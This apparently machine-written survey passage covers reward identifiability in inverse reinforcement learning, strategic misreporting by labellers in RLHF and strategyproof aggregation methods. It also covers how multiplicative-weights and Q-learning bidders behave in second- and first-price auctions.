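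An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward, because it makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for two standard models of such noise, behaviour determines the scale of the reward if the observer knows how noisy the agent is. Even then, behaviour does not reveal potential shaping, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general sets of states and actions.

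If the observer does not know the noise level, the scale is lost again. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, notes that rescaling the reward can look exactly like changing the noise. Suppose an agent gets nothing if it leaves the lever alone and pulls it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u-c)}},$$

where $c$ is the cost of pulling, $u$ is the payment, and a higher $\beta$ means less noise. An agent with a cost of 1 and an agent with twice the cost and twice the noise behave identically until the planner pays them.

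| Agent | Chance of pulling with no payment | Chance of pulling with a payment of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $c=1$, $\beta=1$ | 26.9% | 62.2% |
| $c=2$, $\beta=0.5$ | 26.9% | 43.8% |

An observer can also learn more about an agent's reward by changing the environment. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can change the consequences of actions at will can recover a perfectly rational agent's reward except for its unit and a constant. They consider these unimportant, since an agent does not care whether its reward is in "dollars or cents". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can recover a noisy agent's reward, except for a constant, from its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors.

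Amin and Singh's remark about cents no longer applies when the experimenter can add rewards of known size. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person whose reward in each task is a fixed private part plus a known part that differs between tasks, as in $r+u$. They prove that two private parts lead to the same best behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant. The unit is no longer ambiguous because the known part sets it.

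Their method finds the private part by binary search. Suppose the cost of pulling the lever is between 0 and 2. The planner offers 1 and the agent refuses, so the cost is at least 1. The planner then offers 1.5 and the agent pulls, so the cost is between 1 and 1.5. Each offer halves the range, and ten offers narrow it to about 0.002. The method assumes that the agent acts on its true reward each time. If the agent expected the planner to use its answers to set later payments, it might refuse 1.5 in the hope of getting more, and the planner would then have to satisfy an honesty constraint.

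A planner that never varies its incentives may learn too little. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers planning patrols against poachers. They prove that in some games the leader cannot learn to play well from the response to one fixed policy, however often it observes that response. If the leader instead chooses its policies to be informative, its loss from not knowing the follower's reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ observations, so quadrupling the observations about halves the loss. The planner's constant revisions, which Yang and colleagues present as a reason to doubt that agents have fixed valuations, would also help an observer measure those valuations, as long as the agents have had time to respond.

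Inferring an agent's reward from its actions is easier in auctions because the form of the payoff is known in advance. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) simulated auctions between four learning bidders and tried to infer each bidder's average valuation from its bids. Their estimates came close to the true values, even under first-price rules, where bidders bid less than their valuations.

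They then lowered the other three bidders' valuations in a first-price auction and tested how well the inferred rewards guided the remaining bidder.

| How the bidder chose its bids | Average payoff against the new rivals |
|---|---|
| Using its true valuation | 0.464 |
| Using an inferred valuation, minus the payment | 0.458 |
| Copying its old bidding strategy | 0.386 |
| Using a reward inferred by a neural network with no fixed form | 0.366 |

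The neural network's reward had worked fairly well against the original rivals but failed against new ones, presumably because it had not separated the object's value to the bidder from the effects of that particular auction. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on where an action leads, a reward inferred in one environment can be arbitrarily wrong about actions that have different consequences in another.

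### When the two parts do not simply add

The simple sum no longer holds when a tax is inside a curved utility function. The workers in the tax economy value an extra coin less as they get richer, so taking coins in tax makes each remaining coin worth more to them. Suppose a bidder's utility is the square root of the coins it holds, plus 2 if it owns a painting. With 100 coins, it would pay up to 36 for the painting, because $\sqrt{64}+2=\sqrt{100}$. If the planner first takes 36 coins in tax, the bidder would pay only up to 28, because $\sqrt{36}+2=\sqrt{64}$.

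The planner has changed the bidder's truthful bid. In a second-price auction, the bidder still does best by reporting the most it would pay, whether that is 36 or 28. With several objects, the VCG argument can fail because what a bidder pays for one object affects how much it would pay for another.

But the bidder's utility function and the worker's skills in the tax economy have not changed, so a planner can still ask whether either would gain by imitating somebody else, as Mirrlees did for income tax. Curvature therefore rules out the simple payment formulas but not the honesty constraint.

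The incentive may also change the agent's own reward. To encourage exploration, programmers often give agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. If the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$ on the $N$th visit, a payment that brings an agent to the lever 100 times reduces its bonus there from 1 to 0.1, weakening a motive the agent already had. The rule for the bonus is fixed, so a planner that knew the rule and counted the visits could allow for this, but one that treated $r$ as constant would mispredict the agent's response. Something similar can happen when the reward comes from a model that programmers keep retraining on people's answers.

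Finally, an agent's policy may not maximise the reward it is trained on. Yang and colleagues write that the reward function represents an agent's preference completely, but the agent acts on its policy, which takes time to adjust. Suppose an agent has learned to pull the lever only 1.8% of the time, and the planner now pays it 1.5 per pull, for a net gain of 0.5. With the simple learning rule from the earlier one-lever example, the agent needs more than 120 learning steps before it pulls even half the time. An observer who assumed that it was already maximising its reward would wrongly conclude that pulling cost it more than 1.5.

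This can reduce welfare, as it did in Karten and colleagues' 2025 tax simulation when the planner changed the rates before the workers had adjusted. The workers were language models, so their choices may also reflect the biographies they were given rather than the utility the simulation calculated for them. If agents' policies lag behind or depart from their rewards, the agents still have valuations, but a planner cannot count on the agents to act on them.

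### Incentives that change what people want

Economists usually assume that people's preferences stay the same when incentives change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data are little help in predicting the effect of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a project that estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated how the same consumers would respond to different taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off while raising revenue and cutting pollution. The calculation works only if a new tax changes what cars cost and not how much people like cars. Hwang and Bowles (2017) describe the same assumption in mechanism design, that incentives change only the costs and benefits of an action.

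The best-known evidence against it comes from day-care centres in Israel, where the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied parents who collected their children late. As econlife recounts in *unintended consequences from fines* (2018), six of ten centres introduced a small fine, and the other four were the control group. The number of late parents more than doubled at those six centres and did not fall after they dropped the fine.

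An additive incentive cannot explain this, because a fine added to a fixed dislike of being late can only make lateness less attractive. The usual explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues summarise in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy. Suppose an extra half-hour is worth 12 shekels to a parent, but guilt about keeping a teacher waiting is equivalent to losing 15 shekels, so the parent comes on time. If a fine of 10 shekels replaces the guilt, being late brings a net gain of 2. If the guilt does not return when the fine ends, the gain rises to 12, and the parent keeps coming late.

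However, the fine may have changed parents' beliefs instead. Before it, some might have feared that the centre would turn their child away, and after it they may have concluded that nothing worse than a small charge would happen. Replacing the guilt with a feared penalty of 15 gives the same numbers. On this account, the parents' preferences never changed, and we cannot tell from their lateness alone which account is right.

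The result also does not hold everywhere. Lateness fell in a French city that fined parents for late pick-ups. The city had involved parents in planning the measure and explained the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and with income, and the city could exclude a family as a last resort. The two cases differ in too many ways to show why the Israeli parents reacted as they did, but the French result makes it hard to defend a general rule that fines backfire.

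In *Social Preferences and Public Economics*, Bowles and Hwang (2008) work out how a planner should set incentives when they can weaken people's willingness to help others ("crowding out") or strengthen it ("crowding in"). They find that a planner who takes these effects into account may use incentives either more or less than one who ignores them.

An example of crowding out shows how both can happen. Suppose a citizen contributes 8 hours to a public project out of goodwill, plus one hour for each euro of hourly pay. A planner who wants 10 hours offers €2. If each euro also reduces the hours given out of goodwill by half an hour, the citizen contributes only 9 hours, and the planner has to offer €4 to get 10. So a planner who needs a fixed number of hours should pay more. But a planner who values every extra hour equally, and finds each further euro harder to raise, should pay less, because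 each euro now adds only half an hour. If each euro reduced the goodwill hours by more than one, any payment would lower the total.

In these cases, the fixed part of the reward is no longer fixed:

$$R^i = r^i(s,\mathbf{a},u) + u^i.$$

A planner who knew how goodwill responded to pay could still treat that response as part of the citizen's type. A deeper problem arises when people care about which choices the mechanism offers. *Efficient incentives* (2024) notes that the revelation principle fails in an earlier model for this reason. The principle's proof assumes that people value each outcome the same after a switch to a mechanism that asks for their types. But someone who returns kindness may value a generous offer only because the other person could have made a mean one. If the new mechanism has no message for a mean offer, the generous one no longer shows kindness, and honest reporting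 may stop being an equilibrium.

Yang and colleagues' second reason holds if the mechanism changes how much agents value its outcomes, because the agents then have no fixed valuations to report. Yang and colleagues' own agents don't change in this way. In Escape Room and Cleanup, the planner adds its payments to rewards that stay the same, and in the tax economy, the workers' skills and utility functions exist before the planner sets any tax. The second reason would apply in full only to a simulation that built crowding out into its agents' rewards, which modellers may have good grounds to do when the agents stand in for people.

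## When the reward is learned from what people report

In the examples so far, a programmer wrote each agent's reward function. Nobody knows how to write one that scores answers to arbitrary questions, so developers of language models often learn the reward from people's judgments. The agent still has nothing private to report, but the people who judge its answers do. If those people care how the agent will behave, they may have a reason to misreport.

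The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to match the labellers' choices as closely as possible, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) compares learning people's preferences in this way to reconstructing a signal from observed data.

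Fitting the scores requires an assumption about how people choose. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, a labeller who values two answers at $r$ and $r'$ picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r')}}.$$

A labeller who values one answer 1 unit more than the other picks it 73% of the time, and one who values it 3 units more picks it 95% of the time. Developers can therefore infer how strongly labellers prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it.

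### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose three people are setting how formal an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideal points are 0, 0.4 and 1. If the developer averages their reports and everyone reports honestly, the result is 0.467. The person in the middle can get 0.4 by reporting 0.2 instead.

The median of the honest reports is 0.4, and nobody can gain by moving it, just as none of the three colleagues choosing an office temperature could.

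RLHF with pooled labels combines preferences more like an average than a median. Suppose three labellers each compare answers A and B many times. The first values A one unit more than B, and the other two value B one unit more than A. If they all choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, A wins 73.1% of the first labeller's comparisons and 26.9% of the others', or 42.3% overall. A model fitted to these labels gives answer A 42.3% of the time. If the first labeller exaggerates by picking A every time, the model's rate rises to 51.3%.

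*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that when people's values are weighted sums of known features, a labeller always gains by exaggerating more in this way, however much they already exaggerate, so there is no best report. If all three labellers in the example exaggerate as much as they can, A's share falls to a third.

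This kind of exaggeration is hard to detect. The first labeller does prefer A, so none of their individual choices is false. Only the overall pattern is misleading, and a careful labeller with a strong preference would produce the same pattern.

If every labeller always picks the answer they prefer, the labels carry no information about how strong their preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF then becomes strategyproof, which means the same as dominant-strategy incentive compatible. Each comparison is in effect a vote between two answers, and nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. But strong preferences then count no more than weak ones. If nine people prefer A by 1 and one person prefers B by 100, B is better for the group, yet A gets 90% of the votes. In theory, this can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, but the loss was limited in four sets of real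 choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers.

That result also assumes a model that chooses between two answers in proportion to the votes. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring of several answers gives labellers a different reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a finding by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues that RLHF, when it combines the preferences of people who disagree, implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. Suppose two labellers rank four answers A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. B wins seven comparisons and A wins six, so the policy gives B. If one of the first two falsely moves B to last place, B wins only five comparisons, and the policy gives A.

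### What strategyproof feedback costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formal definition of honest labelling. Each of $k$ labellers has private weights on known features of an answer, such as its length or tone, and values the answer at the weighted sum. An honest labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights. A strategic labeller may choose as if they had any other weights. Let $D_i^*$ be labeller $i$'s honest data, $\tilde D_i$ their data under some false weights, $D_{-i}$ the others' data and $\hat\pi$ the method that turns data into a policy. If $J_i$ is the policy's true value to labeller $i$, the method is strategyproof when

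$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

for every labeller, every set of false weights and anything the others submit. This is the standard that the second-price auction meets, but without payments.

Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not incentive compatible. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, while B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. The first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. The first method maximizes total value, so it picks A, which is worth 1 in total compared with 0.75 for B. But if the first labeller claims to dislike warmth, with a weight of $-1$, the reported total for A drops to 0.5 and the method picks B. The first labeller then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. The second method maximizes the value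 to whoever is worst off, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can also work against it.

A single labeller can also greatly reduce the total value by pretending to care about something irrelevant. Suppose nine labellers each value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while a tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B is also full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller claims to value the emoji at 10, a method that maximizes total reported value picks B, and the true total falls from 9 to 0.01.

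Making a method strategyproof can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. To see why, suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice yields 9.9 in total, and any favourite only about 1. An extension of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to lotteries shows that a strategyproof method can only mix two kinds of rule: giving one labeller their favourite, or choosing between two answers fixed in advance. If there are many possible answers, a fixed pair will rarely include the shared second choice. More data would not help, because the problem remains even if the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly. This is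 a worst case, though, and the loss is much smaller when labellers largely agree.

### A method based on medians

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can set each feature anywhere within its range, independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. If the developer uses the median of the labellers' weights for each feature, the result is essentially a majority vote on each one. A labeller who likes brevity can't gain by exaggerating that preference, because the policy is already as brief as possible if most labellers agree, and the labeller is outvoted if they don't.

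The assumption matters because real features often conflict. Answers A and B violate it, since choosing B for its brevity means giving up warmth. Suppose three labellers give brevity weights of 1, 0 and 0.5 and warmth weights of 0.4, 1 and 0. The medians are 0.5 for brevity and 0.4 for warmth, so A scores 0.45, B scores 0.375, and the policy picks A. But the first labeller values B at 0.75 and A at 0.7. If that labeller falsely reports a warmth weight of 0, the median warmth weight falls to 0 and the policy switches to B.

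In practice, the developer does not see the weights and has to estimate them from choices. The full method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the labeller's choices.
3. Work out every set of medians that could result from picking one point in each region.
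4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. With limited data, errors in the estimates can occasionally make a lie pay. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeller $i$'s misreport gain is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per labeller. Four times as many comparisons therefore roughly halve the bound. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the comparisons tell the developer little about some of the policies that might result. Most guarantees in this field need good data only about the best policy, but a lie could steer the developer towards any of them.

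Leaving out constants, logarithms and the quality of the data, the bound on welfare loss has two parts, $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $k$ is the number of labellers and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. Adding labellers reduces the first part but increases the second, unless $n$ grows faster than $k^2$.

The first part also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as more labellers join. It may not when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of people give humour a weight of $-1$ and 40% give it a weight of 4. The average is 1, so the group would benefit from more humour. But the median stays at $-1$ however many people take part, and the policy removes as much humour as it can.

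### Paying for influence

A median does not reflect how strongly people feel. A designer can use payments to account for strength of feeling without rewarding exaggeration, as in an auction, but first needs to know what the outcomes are worth to people.

In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) simulate an electricity market in which a grid operator needs households to adjust their heating and cooling by a total of 15 kWh. People may find it hard to put a price on a colder room, but they can say which of two plans they prefer. The operator therefore estimates each household's costs from that household's choices between plans, finds the cheapest allocation and pays households by the VCG formula.

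If each household answers $K$ questions, its gain from misreporting is at most roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. When the market runs for many rounds, the total a household can gain by lying grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average gain per round shrinks towards zero. In the simulation, with 1,000 comparisons per household, a household that overstated its cost parameters by 0.2 gained up to 0.22 under a pay-your-bid rule but only 0.01 under VCG. Across the four misreports tested, the largest gain under VCG was 0.03.

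However, a thousand comparisons is a lot to ask of a real household. The method also assumes that costs are weighted sums of known features, and the operator must know how noisy people's choices are to recover the scale of their costs.

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, that share the cost of adapting one language model. These groups must report much more information. Each reports its size and a complete reward model, which gives a value to every possible answer. The provider then trains the language model to maximize the groups' total value, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

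Without payments, a group that values every answer, but some more than others, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Suppose the original model gives answers X and Y equally often. One group values X at 1 and Y at 0.5, and another group of the same size has the opposite values. With a standard penalty, honest reports leave the model unchanged. If the first group claims that Y is worth nothing, the model gives X 62% of the time. The provider can remove the incentive to lie by charging each group for the loss it causes the others, including any increase in the penalty.

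| First group's report | Chance of X | True value to first group | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| Y worth nothing | 62% | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

This extension of VCG makes it a dominant strategy for each group to report its reward model and its size truthfully. If errors shift the reported values by at most $\epsilon$, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its reward model. In tests with a Llama 2 model and two simulated groups, one favouring harmless answers and the other funny ones, a group that exaggerated gained value, but its payment rose by more.

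The main practical problem is computing the payments. To measure how much including a group harms the others, the provider has to train another model without that group, and it has to do this for every group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use versions of the model saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra computation but gives up the strict guarantee of truthfulness. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves truthfulness but may leave the provider paying some groups.

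### Auctions for the next word

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes auctions in which each party reports only one number, its bid. In the paper's example, a holiday resort and an airline each have a language model that writes advertisements, and an auction combines the models' outputs into a joint advertisement. The auction runs separately for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each model supplies its preferred probabilities for the next token, and one of the proposed rules averages them, weighted by the advertisers' bids.

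Suppose the airline's model would mention the airline next with probability 0.8, and the resort's model with probability 0.2. If both bid 1, the combined probability is 0.5. To choose the token, the auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and mentions the airline if the number is below 0.5. If the number is below 0.2, the auction would have mentioned the airline even if it had bid nothing, so the airline pays nothing. If the number is 0.4, the airline had to bid at least 0.5 to be mentioned, so it pays 0.5. As in a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same result.

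Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser prefers one set of probabilities to another if every probability is closer to its target, without crossing to the other side. The advertiser doesn't need to be able to put a value on every possible set. They require that a higher bid brings the probabilities closer to the advertiser's targets in this sense, and that an advertiser pays more exactly when it gets a better result. These conditions are weaker than truthfulness, which would require a true value to compare the bid with.

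The auction also assumes that the designer has access to the advertisers' true models. Dütting and colleagues think it is implausible that an advertiser could usefully misreport its token probabilities. But averaging gives advertisers an incentive to exaggerate, just as it did with the three ideal points. If the airline could submit a model that always mentions it, the combined probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which is closer to its target of 0.8. It would pay about 0.15 on average, whereas to reach 0.6 with its true model, it would have to bid 2 and pay about 0.26.

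Later designs avoid bidding on individual tokens. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out that such bidding requires a lot of communication and proposes that advertisers bid only on the finished text. In 2024, Ermis Soumalias and colleagues designed a mechanism that generates several texts with a reference model and gives advertisers an incentive to report their preferences truthfully.

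### Whether labellers misreport in practice

Most of this work shows that people could gain by misreporting, not that they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat strategic labelling as a possibility and offer no field data. Sun and colleagues, like Landolt and colleagues, simulated the misreports in their experiments.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites some indirect evidence. Weather forecasters sometimes overstate the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan attribute to a wish for more influence over a combined forecast. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claim to have the experience or devices that better-paid tasks require. So people misreport for money and perhaps for influence, but neither case involves labellers trying to steer a model.

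The incentive to misreport probably varies a lot. Someone who labels answers for a fixed fee and never uses the model has little reason to influence it. One person among a thousand can move an average on a scale from 0 to 1 by at most 0.001. A hospital that shares a model with two others has much more influence and a much larger stake in the result.

Misreporting is easier to discourage when the developer can check the answers later. Hao and Duan consider workers who report, for example, whether a road is congested, and who want their reports to have as much influence as possible. The platform later compares the reports with data from road sensors and gives more weight to accurate workers. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then each worker's best strategy and that, over time, the platform does nearly as well as if it had relied on the most accurate worker from the start. A median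 would not achieve this, because it ignores workers' past accuracy. But the method works only for questions of fact, since no sensor can show which of two answers a labeller really prefers.

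## Learning algorithms in auctions where truth is the best bid

A learning agent is not programmed with Vickrey's proof, so it has to find the truthful bid by trial and error. In experiments with very simple auctions, some agents still miss the truthful bid after millions of auctions. This supports Yang and colleagues' third reason for setting incentive compatibility aside, which is that they use their simulations to study changing behaviour, not equilibria.

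### Two ways of learning to bid

Most of this research uses one of two algorithms. Multiplicative weights is a no-regret algorithm, so in the long run no fixed bid would have earned more on average. A common version works as follows:

1. The agent gives every possible bid a weight of 1.
2. It picks a bid at random, with probability proportional to the bid's weight.
3. After the auction, it works out what each possible bid would have earned against the rivals' actual bids.
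4. It multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what that bid would have earned and $\eta$ is a small positive number called the learning rate. It then returns to step 2.

Suppose an agent with a valuation of 0.5 can bid any multiple of 0.1 up to 0.5 in a second-price auction, and its learning rate is 0.1. If its rival bids 0.2, any higher bid would have earned 0.3, so the weights on the bids 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 each grow by about 3%. If its rival bids 0.8, no bid would have earned anything, so no weight changes.

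Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(b)$ of the long-run reward from each bid $b$. The agent usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. It then updates the estimate for the bid it made:

$$Q(b) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(b) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(b')\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the payoff it has just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha=0.05$, the new estimate is 95% old estimate and 5% new evidence. The estimates for all other bids do not change, even if they are badly out of date.

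### A loser with nothing to learn from

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) have two multiplicative-weights agents bid against each other in a long series of second-price auctions for identical objects. The first agent values each object at 1, the second values it at 0.5, and neither may bid more than its valuation. If both bid truthfully, the first agent wins every auction and pays 0.5.

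The high bidder learns to win every time, but the price is lower than under truthful bidding. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the high bidder's bids end up spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, while the low bidder keeps making bids as low as zero. In their simulation, the average price was about 0.27, little more than half of what the seller would have received from truthful bids.

The low bidder's true bid of 0.5 never does worse than its other bids, so its weight never falls below theirs. If bids are in steps of 0.01, the low bidder has 51 to choose from, and it bids 0.5 at least once every 51 auctions on average. Whenever it does, the high bidder would have earned 0.5 with any bid above 0.5 and nothing with any bid below it. The high bidder's bids below 0.5 therefore steadily lose weight relative to those above, and it makes only a limited number of them.

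From then on, the low bidder loses whatever it bids. Every bid would earn zero, so its weights stop changing long before the true bid has much more weight than the others. The few auctions it won early on leave its higher bids with slightly more weight, which is why the average price is 0.27 rather than the 0.25 that bids spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 would give. The high bidder's bids above 0.5 all win at the same price, so their weights grow at the same rate and the bids stay evenly spread.

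Neither agent would gain by bidding differently. The high bidder pays less than it would if its rival were truthful, and the low bidder would lose even if it bid truthfully. A second-price auction has many equilibria in which the loser bids below its valuation, and the agents settle into one of them. Only the seller is worse off, although the low price also gives people a reason to misstate their valuations to the agents that bid for them.

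The problem also occurs with algorithms other than multiplicative weights. Kolumbus and Nisan found it in simulations of follow the perturbed leader, a no-regret algorithm that adds random noise to each bid's past earnings and picks the bid with the highest total. Zhe Feng and colleagues had shown in 2021 that the problem disappears if all the agents first bid at random for a long time. The low bidder then wins often enough to learn that its true bid is the best one.

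### The same learners under a pay-your-bid rule

In a first-price auction, where no bid is dominant, the seller does better with these agents. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations with valuations of 1 and 0.5, the high bidder won almost every auction and paid about 0.5. A winner that bids 0.8 pays 0.8, so the high bidder learns to bid less. If it bids below 0.5, the low bidder can win at a profit and learns to raise its own bid. The low bidder therefore keeps getting useful evidence until the price is close to its valuation.

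Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two bidders with fixed valuations whose algorithms are mean-based, meaning that they rarely pick a bid that would have earned clearly less so far than some other bid. They also assume that the long-run frequencies of the bids converge, though they conjecture that multiplicative weights does not need this assumption. In 2022, Xiaotie Deng and colleagues proved that mean-based algorithms converge to an equilibrium in auctions where two or more bidders share the highest valuation.

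Having no regret does not by itself guarantee a competitive price. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two bidders who both value the object at 1. Suppose their bids always match and are equally often 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73. Each bidder wins half the time and earns 0.271 on average. A fixed bid just above 0.73 would win every auction but earn slightly less than 0.27, and no other fixed bid would do better. Neither bidder therefore has any regret, yet the average price is only 0.46, when competition should have driven it to about 1. No-regret algorithms can be built that converge to this pattern.

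*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) rules out such patterns by requiring the algorithm to meet a stricter condition, no swap regret. Swap regret is what an agent could have gained by consistently replacing one bid with another, such as bidding 0.47 whenever it bid 0.46. In the example, this change would have raised its payoff in those auctions from 0.27 to 0.53. Without assuming that the frequencies settle, the paper proves that all algorithms without swap regret converge in first-price auctions, and it calculates how fast.

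*Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends Kolumbus and Nisan's result to first-price auctions with a reserve price, the lowest bid the seller accepts. If the bidding settles, the winning bid approaches the larger of the reserve price and the second-highest valuation, unless the high bidder's objective ignores what it pays.

### Q-learners give the opposite result

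Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learning agents that both valued the object at 1. The agents could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In both first-price and second-price auctions, the only equilibrium of a single sale is for both agents to bid 0.95. The researchers ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. The agents settled on 0.95 in the second-price auctions, but in the first-price auctions the seller received only 0.24 on average.

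The agents kept no record of past bids, so they could not have sustained this apparent collusion by punishing each other for bidding high. Banchio and Skrzypacz therefore tested several other explanations.

Having a dominant bid to find does not seem to explain why agents bid higher in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. When the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, no bid was dominant, but the agents still reached 0.95 when most of the weight was on the losing bid. The results also hardly changed when agents could try only the bids next to their current one, which suggests that bids stay low in first-price auctions for some reason other than the difficulty of finding a better bid by chance among many unprofitably high ones. The starting bid did not explain the difference either. Agents that started at 0.4 and experimented enough returned to the highest bids in second-price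 auctions but stayed low in first-price ones.

The best-supported explanation is that a first-price auction gives the winner a reason to lower its bid. The lowest bid that still beats the rival's earns the most, so bids tend to drift down after any disturbance. In a second-price auction, all bids above the rival's earn the same amount.

Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing and experiments until it also bids 0.35. Each then earns only 0.325. The agent that raised its bid first still has its estimate for 0.30 from when both agents bid that amount, so 0.30 now looks better than 0.35. If both agents happen to try lower bids at around the same time, they return to the low bids they started with.

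The agents therefore do not settle on a single low bid. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let them keep experimenting for 100 million auctions, their bids kept moving among several low levels. The bids rarely fell to 0.05, probably because an agent bidding that little almost never wins while its rival is still bidding at random.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two studies differ in more than the choice of algorithm.

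| | Multiplicative weights | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Valuations | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Highest bid allowed | the agent's own valuation | 0.95 |
| What an agent learns after an auction | what every bid would have earned | what its own bid earned |
| Average price, second-price auction | 0.27 (0.5 if truthful) | 0.95 |
| Average price, first-price auction | about 0.5 | 0.24 |

The second-price results differ because the valuations differ. An agent that values the object at 0.5 cannot profitably beat one that bids above 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer one losing bid to another. When both agents value the object at 1 and neither can bid more than 0.95, a loser can always do better by bidding higher. Even against a bid of 0.95, it can bid the same, win half the time and earn 0.025 on average. Banchio and Skrzypacz set the limit below 1 to give the agents a strict incentive to bid high.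 They call unequal valuations the most interesting question they left open. A Q-learner with the lower valuation would probably have the same trouble as Kolumbus and Nisan's low bidder, because all its losing bids would also earn zero.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran a version of the first-price auctions in which the Q-learners were shown their rival's bid after each auction and used it to update the estimates for all their bids. With this feedback, the agents bid close to the competitive level. Once the rival has moved to 0.35, the agent can calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for 0.30 quickly falls and it has no reason to go back. When Google switched its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it similarly began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won.

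The low bids also depend on the two agents being alike. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced them but found that they did not persist when the Q-learners had different settings. They also disappeared when a Q-learner competed with another popular algorithm, such as Exp3.

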